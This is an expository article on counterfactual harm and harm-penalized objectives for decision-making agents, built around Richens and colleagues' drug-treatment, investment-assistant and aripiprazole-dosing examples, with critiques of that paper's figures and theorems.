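# Training and constraining agents to minimize expected counterfactual harm

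## What counterfactual harm is and why outcome statistics miss it

Counterfactual harm is the amount by which an action leaves a person worse off than they would have been under some default action, such as no treatment or standard care. If the person would have done no better under the default, the harm is zero. The idea combines the philosophy of harm with causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Researchers use it to train or constrain agents, which are programs or rules that choose actions affecting people, such as a rule that recommends a drug dose. An agent that does well on average can still make many individuals worse off, and the usual outcome statistics may not show it.

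### Two treatments with the same survival rate

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) introduces the problem by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an unforeseeable allergic reaction.

The two treatments have the same survival rate. Of 100 patients on treatment 1, the drug cures 60, and half of the other 40 survive as they would have without it, for a total of 80. Treatment 2 cures 80. A hospital that compared death rates would count 20 deaths per 100 patients under either drug and would have no reason to prefer one. Richens and colleagues hold that doctors nonetheless favour treatment 1. They cite no survey for this, but their reason is easy to follow: everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died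 without it, while some of those who die after treatment 2 would have lived.

Counting those patients requires knowing how each one would fare both with the drug and without it. Richens and colleagues assume that three hidden traits, which occur independently, determine these outcomes. Half of patients are robust and recover untreated. Four in ten are resistant to treatment 1, and two in ten are allergic to treatment 2. Every 100 patients therefore divide into the following groups.

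| Fate of the patient | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survives with or without the drug | 50 | 40 |
| Dies without it, survives with it (saved) | 30 | 40 |
| Survives without it, dies with it (harmed) | 0 | 10 |
| Dies with or without the drug | 20 | 10 |
| Total surviving with the drug | 80 | 80 |

Treatment 1 saves 30 patients and harms none. Treatment 2 saves 40 and harms 10. Both have the same survival rate, because it reflects only the net number of patients saved, which is 30 in each case.

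Each row of the table describes a pair of potential outcomes. A potential outcome $Y(a)$ is the outcome a given person would have under action $a$. Here it is 1 if the person survives and 0 if they die, and $Y(0)$ is the outcome without treatment. Every patient has a value of $Y(0)$, $Y(1)$ and $Y(2)$, but we observe only the value for the action taken. If a patient dies after treatment 2, the doctor observes $Y(2)=0$ and never learns $Y(0)$.

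Medical statisticians handle this gap by using averages. The average treatment effect is the mean of $Y(a)-Y(0)$ over the population. Because the mean of a difference equals the difference of the means, a randomized trial can estimate this effect from two separate groups of people. The group that gets the drug provides an estimate of the mean of $Y(a)$, and the group that goes without it provides an estimate of the mean of $Y(0)$. For each of the two treatments, the average effect is 0.8 − 0.5, a gain of 30 percentage points.

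The number of people harmed does not split up this way, because it depends on which values of $Y(a)$ and $Y(0)$ occur together in the same person, that is, on their joint distribution. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) explain in *Counterfactual Harm* that a trial identifies the distribution of each potential outcome separately, meaning that ideal data would determine it exactly, but does not identify the joint distribution. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from web design. Half of all users click a button on the old page, and half click it on the new one. The redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have led every user who used to ignore the button to click it and every user who used to click it to stop. The click rates would be the same in both cases.

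A structural causal model lets us make statements about both outcomes at once. It consists of equations that compute each observed variable from its direct causes and a noise term, and a probability distribution for the noise. The noise is the only source of randomness, so once its values are fixed, the equations determine what happens under every action, including those not taken.

In the example, the noise consists of the patient's three traits. An untreated patient survives if robust, a patient on treatment 1 survives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 survives if not allergic. To find the probability that treatment 2 kills someone who would have lived untreated, we run the same patient through the equations twice, changing only the action, and add up the probabilities of all combinations of traits that give death with the drug and survival without it. Only robust,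 allergic patients fit, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. For treatment 1 it is zero, because any patient who would survive untreated is robust and so would also survive treatment 1.

The multiplication is valid only because robustness and allergy are independent in the model. If the allergy affected only patients who would have died of the disease, treatment 2 would save 30 patients and harm none, and survival would still be 80%. Outcome data from a trial therefore cannot distinguish the two treatments, and the count of ten harmed patients comes from the assumed model.

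### The account of harm behind the count

Richens and colleagues take their comparison from philosophy, where it is called the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, calls it probably the most widely held account, although he attacks it. On this view, an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it, and it benefits her if and only if she would have been worse off. The account concerns overall harm and benefit, so someone who breaks your leg while saving your life has benefited you, despite harming you in one respect.

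Part of the account's appeal is its explanation that death is usually bad for the person who dies because she loses the good life she would otherwise have had. Its best-known difficulty is preemption. In Carlson's example, you punch me and break my nose, but if you hadn't, somebody else would have hit me with a baseball bat and injured me worse. The account implies that you benefited me, which many people find plainly false.

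The medical example contains a mild case of the same thing. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients in 100, but the table lists only ten as harmed, because the disease would have killed the other ten anyway. Whether ten is the right count depends on its purpose. It seems right for deciding whether to treat, since the treatment leaves the other ten no worse off. A coroner recording causes of death might well count all 20.

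Richens and colleagues offer a path-specific version of their measure for cases of preemption, where another agent would otherwise have done the damage. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. The path-specific version compares the theft with a world in which Alice leaves the clubs alone and Eve still does nothing, as she did in the actual world. Bob then keeps his clubs, so Alice's theft counts as harm. Users of this version have to decide which causal paths to include, and no formula determines that choice.

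Carlson's own objection is that a person may have no reason to avoid harm defined this way. Suppose you can throw a dart at board 1, which pays $1,000, or at board 2, which pays $100. A thin ring around board 1 pays $1,200, but you are not skilled enough to hit it at will. If you hit board 1 but would have hit the ring had you missed, you are $200 worse off, so your throw counts as a harm on this account. If you hit board 2, where a miss would have paid nothing, your throw counts as a benefit. An agent that avoided harm in this sense would therefore steer you towards the $100 board.

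The reversal arises because each throw is compared with its own default. If both throws are compared with the same default, the one that leaves you richer can never involve more harm than the other. The formal definition below uses a single default for all available actions, which removes the practical worry in the darts case but not every philosophical one. Carlson tentatively argues that versions of the account that name their comparison explicitly still have trouble explaining why harm matters. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) announces a paper by Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student there, that sets out to criticize counterfactual accounts. He considers these accounts dominant and thinks the objections from special cases have limited force.

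### From the account to a formula

To make the account computable, Richens and colleagues replace the phrase "had the agent not performed it" with a named default action $\bar a$, whose choice is a separate question. They measure how well off a person is by a utility function $U(a,x,y)$, which assigns a number to each combination of action $a$, context $x$ (a patient's medical history, say) and outcome $y$. The harm of an action whose outcome has already occurred is then

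$$h(a,x,y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,Y(\bar a))-U(a,x,y)\}\;\big|\;a,x,y\big].$$

The expression inside the braces is the utility the person would have had under the default minus the utility she actually got. Since $Y(\bar a)$ is unknown, the formula averages over its possible values, weighting each by its probability under the structural causal model, given what happened. The benefit $b(a,x,y)$ is the same expression with the two utilities swapped.

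Let the default be no treatment, and let utility be 1 for survival and 0 for death. A patient who died after treatment 2 must have been allergic, but her death is no evidence about whether she was robust, because the model makes the two traits independent. The chance that she would have lived untreated is therefore still one half, and the harm is 0.5. A patient who died after treatment 1 cannot have been robust, so she would have died untreated too, and the harm is zero.

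These are verdicts after the fact. An agent choosing an action needs a forecast, which it gets by averaging the harm over the outcomes the action might produce:

$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x]=\sum_y P(y\mid a,x)\,h(a,x,y).$$

For treatment 2, this gives an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1, which corresponds to the ten harmed patients in the table. The same procedure gives an expected benefit of 0.4. For treatment 1, the expected harm is 0 and the expected benefit is 0.3.

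The forecast depends on what the agent knows about the patient. If a test revealed the allergy in advance, the expected harm of treatment 2 would be 0.5 for patients who tested positive and zero for everyone else. The population average would still be 0.1 if everyone took the drug, but an agent with the test results could withhold it from allergic patients.

The maximum with zero keeps gains from cancelling losses. Without it, a patient who would have died untreated and survives on treatment 2 would contribute −1 to the total, and the 40 patients saved would swamp the ten harmed. "Harm" would come to −0.3 for treatment 2 and −0.3 for treatment 1, which is the average treatment effect with its sign reversed. With the maximum in place, each person contributes to harm or to benefit and never negatively to either. Richens and colleagues prove that the two quantities together account for the whole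 change in expected utility:

$$\mathbb{E}[b\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x]=\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\mathbb{E}[U\mid \bar a,x].$$

The proof uses only the identity $\max\{0,d\}-\max\{0,-d\}=d$, which holds for any number $d$. In the example, 0.3 − 0 and 0.4 − 0.1 both equal 0.3. An agent that maximizes expected utility responds only to this difference, so it is indifferent between an action that helps 30 people and one that helps 40 but harms ten others.

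Richens and colleagues call expected utility a factual objective because one can compute it from the context, the action and the outcome that followed. To give the rows of the table separate values, a utility function must depend on what would have happened as well as what did. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (2022) defines such a function, in which the gain or loss from treating a person can differ across all four rows.

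### How many people, and how much

The harm rate, $P(Y(a)<Y(\bar a))$, is the share of people who do worse under the chosen action than under the default. In the two-treatment example, the harm rate is 10% and the expected harm is 0.1, but they match only because every harmed patient loses exactly one unit of utility. Kallus calls the harm rate the fraction negatively affected, and *The Promises of Multiple Experiments* (2025) calls it the treatment harm rate. It can be large even when the average effect is zero or positive. Kallus points out that if survival with a drug and survival without it were independent coin flips, the average effect would be zero, but a quarter of patients would be worse off for taking the drug. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, describe an intervention that benefits 60% of a group and harms the other 40%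 by the same amount. A decision-maker who looked only at the average effect would give it to everyone.

Jin and Egami study rules for deciding whom to treat. They count a person as harmed only if the rule treats her and she would have done better without treatment, and the harm rate is the share of the whole population harmed in this way. A rule can therefore lower its harm rate either by not treating the people whom treatment would hurt or by treating fewer people overall, so a rule that treats nobody has a harm rate of zero.

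The harm rate leaves out the size of each loss. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wu and Shi (2026) therefore also define the harm value, which is the average shortfall, counting people who lose nothing as zero. When utility is just the outcome, this is the same as the expected harm of Richens and colleagues. The harm rate and harm value can rank treatments in opposite orders. Suppose ten in every 100 patients lose one point each on a 100-point health scale because of drug A, while one in every 100 loses 50 points because of drug B. Drug A has the higher harm rate (10% against 1%), but drug B has the higher harm value (0.5 points per patient against 0.1).

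An advantage of the harm rate is that it requires only a ranking of outcomes from worse to better, whereas expected harm requires a number for how much worse each one is. Sawant and Stensrud rank six possible results of tuberculosis treatment, from death within a year to a full cure without side effects. On that ranking, a patient who is cured with side effects but would otherwise have been cured without them counts as harmed, and so does a patient who dies but would otherwise have been cured. The harm rate gives the two cases equal weight. Expected harm can weight them differently, but only if someone specifies how much worse death is than side effects such as nausea.

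A designer can build the chosen quantity into an agent's decisions in two ways. A penalty multiplies harm by a harm weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the agent's objective. Richens and colleagues penalize expected harm, and Li and colleagues mainly penalize the harm rate. A cap limits harm to a maximum, α, and the agent pursues the best average outcome it can reach within that limit. Jin and Egami cap the harm rate.

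## How a harm penalty changes what an agent chooses

A harm penalty changes only the quantity an agent maximizes, not its options. How much this affects the agent's choices depends on how ordinary expected utility already treats harm.

### From indifference to an exchange rate

The earlier decomposition, in which expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default, assumes that no hidden factor influences both the choice of action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues make this assumption throughout. If such a factor existed, the people who receive the action might have fared unusually well or badly under the default too, and the average for everyone else would be the wrong comparison.

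Expected benefit and expected harm each depend on the joint distribution of a person's outcomes with and without the action. Their difference depends only on the average outcome in each case, because the joint distribution cancels in the subtraction. An agent that maximizes expected utility therefore needs no counterfactual model, but it also cannot respond to harm separately from benefit.

A utility maximizer therefore accepts any increase in harm that comes with an equal increase in benefit, which is why it was indifferent between the two treatments in the earlier example. If treatment 2 had saved eleven more patients per 100 than treatment 1 while harming ten more, the agent would have chosen it.

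Richens and colleagues remove this indifference by subtracting a multiple of the harm. Their harm-penalized objective is

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid a,x]=\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,x]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x],$$

where λ is the harm weight. Using the decomposition to replace expected utility gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid a,x]=\mathbb{E}[U\mid\bar a,x]+\mathbb{E}[b\mid a,x]-(1+\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[h\mid a,x].$$

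The first term is the same for every action, so the agent's choice depends on the other two. Harm has a weight of 1+λ because expected utility already counts each loss once and the penalty adds λ more. An action with one extra unit of expected harm must bring 1+λ extra units of expected benefit to be equally attractive. With λ = 1, the agent accepts one more harmed patient only if at least two more are saved. With λ = 0, the agent just maximizes expected utility, and with a negative λ it would give up utility to cause harm.

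Under the same formula, the agent departs from the default only if another action's expected benefit is more than 1+λ times its expected harm, because the default has no benefit or harm relative to itself. The original treatment 2 has an expected benefit four times its expected harm. If treatment 1 were unavailable, an agent with λ above 3 would therefore leave everyone untreated, even though treatment 2 raises survival from 50 in 100 to 80 in 100.

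*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, by Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, arrives at a similar weighting from the Hippocratic principle of doing no harm. They read the principle as implying that causing the death of a patient who would have survived untreated is worse than withholding a treatment that would have saved one. The harm-penalized objective has the same asymmetry. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, each patient saved adds 1, each patient harmed subtracts 1+λ, and the rest add nothing. Ben-Michael et al. also prove that even ideal data do not identify the expected value of such a utility, because when benefit and harm have different weights, it depends on the joint distribution of outcomes with and without treatment.

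### A drug that saves slightly more people

In the original example, any positive λ makes the agent choose treatment 1, because the two treatments have the same survival rate and treatment 1 is less harmful. Suppose instead that treatment 2 cures 81% of patients and kills 19%, so that choosing treatment 1 lowers survival. As before, half of patients would recover untreated, and the allergy is independent of whether a patient would do so. The figures per 1,000 patients are then as follows.

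| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Saved by the drug | 300 | 405 |
| Harmed by the drug | 0 | 95 |
| Total surviving | 800 | 810 |

A utility maximizer now strictly prefers treatment 2, which gives ten more survivors per 1,000, even though 95 people die who would have lived without any drug.

The penalized agent gives treatment 1 a score of 0.80 and treatment 2 a score of 0.81 − 0.095λ. The scores are equal when λ = 0.01/0.095, or about 0.105, and above that value the agent switches to treatment 1. The patient counts give the same threshold. Per 1,000 patients, treatment 2 saves 105 more than treatment 1 and harms 95 more, which is about 1.105 saved for each one harmed. An agent that considers a death caused by the drug even 11% worse than a death it failed to prevent will therefore choose treatment 1, although ten fewer patients survive.

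The agent can't tell the patients apart, so it switches all of them from treatment 2 to treatment 1 once the harm penalty passes the threshold. If the patients were tested for the allergy, both agents would make the same choice, giving treatment 2 to the 810 patients without the allergy and treatment 1 to the other 190. Then 962 patients would survive, and none would be harmed.

The threshold also depends on assuming that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would recover untreated, which a trial cannot check. If only patients who would have died untreated had the allergy, no value of λ would make the agent switch. If only patients who would have recovered untreated had it, the drug would harm 190 people per 1,000 and the threshold would fall to about 0.053.

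### The investment assistant

Richens and colleagues use an example they call the assistant paradox to test whether a risk-averse agent avoids harm without a counterfactual penalty. Alice has put $80 into shares, and her return follows a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation are both $100. She asks an AI assistant to manage the investment, and it has three options. It can multiply the stake by any number $K$ from 0 to 20, which multiplies the return by the same number. It can make a trade that adds $10 to the return with certainty. Or it can cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave the investment alone.

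The counterfactual is unusually easy to work out here because the market moves the same way whatever the assistant does. Anyone who sees how the market moved can calculate what Alice's investment would have earned if the assistant had left it alone, whereas nobody can calculate how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment.

Richens and colleagues derive a formula for cases like this one, in which the outcome of each action is a mean plus a standard deviation times one shared draw of normal noise. When utility is just the outcome, the expected harm is

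$$\mathbb{E}[h\mid a]=|\Delta\sigma|\,\varphi(z)-\Delta U\,\Phi(-z),\qquad z=\frac{\Delta U}{|\Delta\sigma|}.$$

Here $\Delta U$ and $\Delta\sigma$ are the changes in the mean and standard deviation compared with the default, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution functions. Multiplying the stake by 20 raises both the mean and the standard deviation by $1,900, so $z=1$ and the expected harm is $1,900 × 0.0833, or about $158. The sure $10 leaves the standard deviation unchanged and makes Alice better off in every case, so its harm is zero.

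| Option | Mean return | Standard deviation | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave the investment alone | $100 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Multiply the stake by 20 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,058 | $158 |
| Add a sure $10 | $110 | $100 | $10 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | $0 | $31 | $51 |

An agent that maximizes the expected return multiplies the stake by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

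As is standard in portfolio theory, the variance-averse agent maximizes the mean return minus a weight ρ times the variance. Multiplying the stake by $K$ scores $100K-10{,}000K^2\rho$. The best multiple is $K=1/(200\rho)$, which scores $1/(4\rho)$, provided it doesn't exceed the limit of 20. The sure $10 scores $110-10{,}000\rho$, and cancelling always scores 80.

As ρ rises, the agent chooses smaller multiples. At ρ = 1/320, or 0.003125, the best multiple is 1.6 and that multiple scores 80. Beyond that point the agent cancels. The sure $10 is never the best choice, since its score drops to 80 at ρ = 0.003, where multiplying the stake still scores about 83.

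The agent rejects the option of adding $10 because it does not change the variance of Alice's return. The agent subtracts the full 10,000ρ from that option's score, although her return would have varied just as much if the agent had done nothing. Cancelling her investment removes both the variance and the deduction. The agent therefore prefers cancelling, which leaves Alice $20 worse off on average, to an option that beats her own investment by $10 however the market moves.

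Deducting only the variance in excess of the default's would not help, because it would change every score by the same amount. The agent could instead penalize the variance of the difference between Alice's return and what she would have earned anyway. The sure $10 has no such variance, so the agent would choose it once ρ exceeded 0.025. The example therefore strongly supports comparing each outcome with its counterfactual, but expected harm is not the only measure that does this.

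The third agent maximizes the mean return minus λ times the expected harm. For multiples of 1 or more, its score is $100K-8.33(K-1)\lambda$, where 8.33 is the average loss on Alice's own investment when gains count as zero. This is linear in $K$, so the best multiple is always either 20 or 1. A multiple of 20 scores $2{,}000-158.3\lambda$ and a multiple of 1 scores 100, while the sure $10 scores 110 for any λ. The agent therefore switches from a multiple of 20 to the sure $10 when λ reaches 1,890/158.3, or about 11.94. It never cancels, because cancelling has a lower mean and more expected harm than the sure $10.

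Richens and colleagues derive the same switching points in their appendix, apart from a rounding difference in the harm-averse agent's, which they give as 11.93. In their main text, they put the variance-averse agent's cancellation point at 0.0032 instead of 0.003125. The larger number is roughly where the sure $10 becomes better than multiplying the stake, but cancelling is already better than both at that point. They also write there that this agent reduces Alice's investment, but it switches directly from a multiple of 1.6 to cancelling, without ever choosing a multiple below 1.

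Richens and colleagues also make some errors in the appendix, but none of them changes what any of the three agents chooses. The harm of shrinking the stake should be about $108.3(1-K)$, but they give the coefficient as 59.9. A sign error makes the harm of cancelling too low. The best multiple once λ exceeds 12 should be 1, but they give it as zero.

The harm-averse agent is still far from cautious. At λ = 11 it counts every dollar of harm twelve times, but it still multiplies the stake by 20. Alice has a 16% chance of losing money, and her average loss in those cases is about $1,050 on an original stake of $80. The penalty is proportional to the loss, so one loss of $1,000 counts the same as ten losses of $100. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that harm-averse agents can still handle risk badly. If Alice especially dreads large losses, her utility function has to include that dread, because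 expected harm measured in dollars doesn't capture it.

### Choosing a dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues also apply the penalty to a model that comes from clinical trials. Aripiprazole is an antipsychotic drug. Crippa and Orsini (2016), in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*, pooled five randomized trials that had given patients placebo or one of several fixed doses. The trials measured symptoms on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, which has 30 items scored from 1 to 7, so that totals run from 30 to 210. Crippa and Orsini fitted a curve for the average improvement over placebo at a dose of $a$ milligrams a day:

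$$0.937\,a-1.156\,s(a).$$

The function $s(a)$ is a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces joined at doses of 0, 10 and 30 mg. The fitted improvement rises to 10.4 points at 19.3 mg/day and then declines slightly.

To calculate harm, Richens and colleagues turn the two coefficients into random quantities with variances of 0.03 and 0.10. They use the improvement in symptoms as the utility and a dose of zero as the default, so a patient suffers harm when the random coefficients make the drug worse than no drug. The effect of a dose $a$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.03a^2+0.10\,s(a)^2}$, which grows with the dose, and the formula from the investment example gives the expected harm.

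The best dose is 19.3 mg/day with λ = 0 and falls to 17.3 mg/day with λ = 100. Richens and colleagues also report that a lower dose can reduce harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the treatment effect. That dose is about 16.3 mg/day, which is below the one the agent chooses at λ = 100. Their formula gives the following figures for the three doses, in points on the symptom scale.

| Dose (mg/day) | Average improvement | Expected harm | Loss of effect | Reduction in harm |
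|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 19.3 | 10.40 | 0.0053 | | |
| 17.3 | 10.31 | 0.0012 | 0.9% | 78% |
| 16.3 | 10.19 | 0.0005 | 2.0% | 90% |

A slightly smaller dose has almost the same average effect because the curve is flat near its peak, while harm is still rising steeply there. With any smooth curve that peaks where harm is still rising, even a tiny λ would lower the dose a little. The agents in the two earlier examples had no intermediate options, so each jumped from one option to another.

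There is very little harm to reduce in absolute terms. Lowering the dose from 19.3 to 16.3 mg/day avoids less than 0.005 points of harm, on a scale where the smallest possible change in one patient's score is a whole point. It also gives up about 0.21 points of average improvement, so an agent would need a λ of about 44 or more to prefer the lower dose. Richens and colleagues consider a large λ appropriate because medical treatments need a high ratio of benefit to harm, though how to set λ is a separate question. Their conclusion that ignoring harm will often lead to "extreme harm values" is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

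### What the random coefficients stand for

A more basic problem is that the harm figure describes harm to patients only if the coefficients vary between patients. Richens and colleagues call the coefficients random effects, a term statisticians use for quantities that vary between individuals or between studies. Their appendix refers to Crippa and Orsini for the values.

In Crippa and Orsini's paper, however, 0.03 and 0.10 are the variances of the pooled estimates. They measure estimation error, or how far the fitted average curve might be from the true one because the trials had a limited number of patients. Crippa and Orsini use them to draw a confidence interval around the curve. They have a separate term for differences between studies, and a statistical test found no substantial ones. They could not tell from their data how the drug's effect varies between patients, because they had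 only the size, mean and standard deviation of each group.

The figure Richens and colleagues calculated is therefore the expected loss from the possibility that aripiprazole is worse than placebo on average. More trials would shrink it towards zero, even if the drug were making a sizeable minority of patients worse.

The calculation also omits the covariance between the two coefficients, which Richens and colleagues assume for simplicity to be independent. Crippa and Orsini report a covariance of −0.05, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.9. Because of the minus sign in the fitted curve and how the two estimates vary together, their errors largely cancel in the predicted effect. Including the covariance reduces the standard deviation at 19.3 mg/day from about 4.0 points to 1.7. Expected harm then falls to less than a billionth of a point, and a λ of 100 would not change the dose.

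The true harm to patients could be much larger than the study's figure. If the drug's effect were normally distributed across patients, with an average of 10.4 points and a standard deviation of 10, the expected harm would be about 0.8 points, roughly 150 times the study's figure.

Even this calculation assumes that, apart from the drug's own effect, a patient's illness would take the same course with or without the drug. Richens and colleagues make the same assumption when they let the remaining noise in their model cancel out. If each patient's outcomes on the drug and on placebo were instead independent, each with a standard deviation of 25 points (within the range the trials recorded), the expected harm would be about 9.5 points, nearly as large as the average benefit of treatment. Independence is probably too extreme an assumption, but the group averages in the trials fit all these figures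 equally well.

Researchers have tried to estimate how much patients differ by comparing the spread of outcomes on antipsychotics with the spread on placebo. *Understanding variability*, an article on this kind of meta-analysis, describes two attempts by McCutcheon and colleagues that used the same 17,202 people. The first found less variation among those on medication, and the second found more. In the first, the team assumed that patients who improve more on placebo also gain more from the drug, but they later used data on individual patients to argue that these patients gain less. If so, the patients most likely to recover without medication tend to gain least from it and have the most to lose.

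There is a case for a lower dose of aripiprazole even without a harm penalty. Crippa and Orsini estimate that 10.4 mg/day produces 80% of the maximum effect, and they suggest that a dose in this range may avoid side effects. Sabe, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Antipsychotics for negative and positive symptoms of schizophrenia*, put the dose that achieves 95% of the effect at 11 to 12 mg/day, depending on the type of symptom. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, a meta-analysis of 131 studies with 40,715 participants, finds that the effect of most antipsychotics levels off within the low to medium part of the approved range. Richens and colleagues use a utility function that counts only symptoms. If side effects grow with the dose, a utility function that included them would favour less than 19.3 mg/day even with λ set to zero.

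## Why fixed reward functions cannot replace the penalty in every environment

A designer might hope to build an aversion to harm into an ordinary reward, which, unlike a harm penalty, does not require a causal model.

A fixed reward function can replace the penalty in the two-treatment example. Let the reward be 1 for survival, −0.5 for a death after treatment 2, and 0 for any other death. Treatment 1 scores 0.80, treatment 2 scores 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.70, and no treatment scores 0.50, so the agent chooses treatment 1. The harm-penalized objective with λ = 1 gives exactly the same scores, because a patient who dies after treatment 2 had an even chance of surviving untreated. The same method works in any environment that stays fixed, because each combination of context, action and outcome then has a fixed amount of harm, which the designer can subtract from the reward in advance.

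Richens and colleagues argue that any reward learned from human feedback, however well it works at first, will fail after some change in the environment. They imagine an AI assistant that manages Alice's health and learns from ratings by Alice and her clinicians. The raters mark down treatments that seem worse than standard care, which might have the same effect as the penalty without anyone calculating the harm.

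### Harm that brings no gain

This argument requires a test for unnecessary harm that does not depend on λ. An action is strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. In the original example, treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 has the same survival rate and harms nobody. If treatment 2 saved even one more patient in a thousand, it would no longer be strictly harmful, because treatment 1 would then save fewer patients.

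An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if at least one policy that maximizes it sometimes takes a strictly harmful action, even if other policies that maximize it never do. Expected utility is strictly harmful in the original example because both treatments maximize it, so an agent that maximizes it might choose the harmful one.

Theorem 2 of Richens and colleagues states that, for any λ above zero, the harm-penalized objective is not strictly harmful in any environment. This follows almost directly from the definition. If another action had at least as much expected utility and less expected harm, it would have a higher score, so the agent would not have chosen the strictly harmful one.

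It is also a weak guarantee. No action can be less harmful than the default, so an agent that always takes the default is never strictly harmful, even if it leaves half its patients to die of a treatable disease.

### A change that defeats the hand-tuned reward

The environmental changes considered here are outcome distribution shifts, which alter the equation or the noise that produces the outcome, but not the user's utility function. The agent may retrain after a shift, but its reward function stays fixed.

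Suppose the two drugs swap effects after their makers reformulate them. Treatment 1 now saves 40 patients in 100 and harms 10, and treatment 2 saves 30 and harms none. The last two rows of the table compare the hand-tuned reward with the harm-penalized objective at λ = 1.

| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 before | Treatment 2 before | Treatment 1 after | Treatment 2 after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
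| Saved | 30 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Harmed | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total surviving | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Average hand-tuned reward | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Average harm-penalized score | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The agent with the hand-tuned reward still chooses treatment 1, which is now strictly harmful. Retraining does not help, because the survival rates have not changed and the reward still penalizes deaths after the wrong drug.

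This failure can also occur when the survival rates differ. If the new treatment 2 saved 35 patients instead of 30, 85 in 100 would survive and the treatment would still harm nobody. Its average reward would be 0.85 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.775, so the agent would still prefer treatment 1, even though that treatment has five fewer survivors and harms ten patients. The agent would choose treatment 2 only if its survival rate exceeded about 86.7%.

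### Theorems 3 and 4

The general theorems assume outcome dependence. A utility function is outcome dependent for a set of actions if, for any two of them, the best outcome under either is better than the worst outcome under the other. When the choice is between treatment and no treatment, this fails only if one option is preferable whatever happens, as for a patient who would rather be treated and die than go untreated and live.

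Richens and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that if the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default action and one other action, some shift in the outcome distribution makes expected utility strictly harmful. They reduce each action to its best and worst outcomes and choose probabilities that give the two actions equal expected utility. They also make a person's outcomes under the two actions independent, so some people do worse under the non-default action than they would have under the default. The default does no harm, so the other action is strictly harmful, and an agent that maximizes expected utility might choose it because the two actions are tied.

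An action that maximizes expected utility can be strictly harmful only if another action has exactly the same expected utility. Any difference in survival would remove the problem, and in the proof's example, so would a rule to take the default whenever there is a tie. Theorem 3 is therefore much narrower than the paper's interpretation of it, that an agent maximizing the user's utility *will* cause unnecessary harm after some shift. The theorem shows only that the agent might, if it breaks a tie the wrong way.

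Theorem 4 applies to every factual objective, including every ordinary reward. If the user's utility is outcome dependent for the default action and two other actions, then for any such reward there is a shift that makes it strictly harmful.

The proof starts from an environment in which all three actions have the same expected utility and both non-default actions do some harm. If those two actions do equal harm, Richens and colleagues construct two new environments by changing how the outcomes of action 1 and the default are paired within each person. Action 1 becomes more harmful in the first environment and less harmful in the second, while each action keeps the same overall distribution of outcomes. To avoid strict harm, the reward function would have to favour action 2 in the first environment and action 1 in the second. But each action has the same average reward in both, so the reward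 function must fail in at least one. If the two actions start with unequal harm, the proof replaces the more harmful one with a lottery between it and the default, with odds that make the harm equal.

The theorem as stated has a counterexample when the default action is available. A reward of 1 for taking the default and 0 for anything else is factual and never strictly harmful. The proof avoids this counterexample by limiting the agent's choice to action 2 and either action 1 or the lottery, so it covers only choices from a restricted set of actions. The reformulated drugs example shows that the problem can still arise when the default is available, because leaving the patient untreated scores only 0.50 there and the agent has good reason to treat.

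### The shifted dose model

Richens and colleagues give a more concrete example based on their aripiprazole model. The agent is variance-averse, like the one in the investment example, with a weight ρ on the variance. In the original model, the variance rises with the dose, so this agent chooses a lower dose and does less harm than an agent that maximizes the average.

They then add a noise term, $\eta(10-0.5a)$, where $\eta$ is a standard normal variable and $a$ is the dose in milligrams a day. The term's standard deviation is 10 points in untreated patients and falls to zero at 20 mg/day. The total variance is lowest at about 16.7 mg/day, while the average improvement is still greatest at 19.3 mg/day. The variance-averse agent therefore chooses a dose between the two, depending on ρ. Richens and colleagues state that for any positive ρ this dose is both less effective and more harmful than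 19.3 mg/day, and so strictly harmful.

Whether this claim holds depends on how the new noise relates to the old. It holds under the paper's formula for expected harm, which treats all the noise that varies with the dose as a single random draw. But the equation printed in the paper has $\eta$ as a separate variable, and if $\eta$ is independent of the other noise, the comparison reverses.

| | 16.7 mg/day | 19.3 mg/day |
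|---|---:|---:|
| Average improvement (points) | 10.25 | 10.40 |
| Expected harm, one shared noise term | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Expected harm, separate noise terms | 0.56 | 0.88 |

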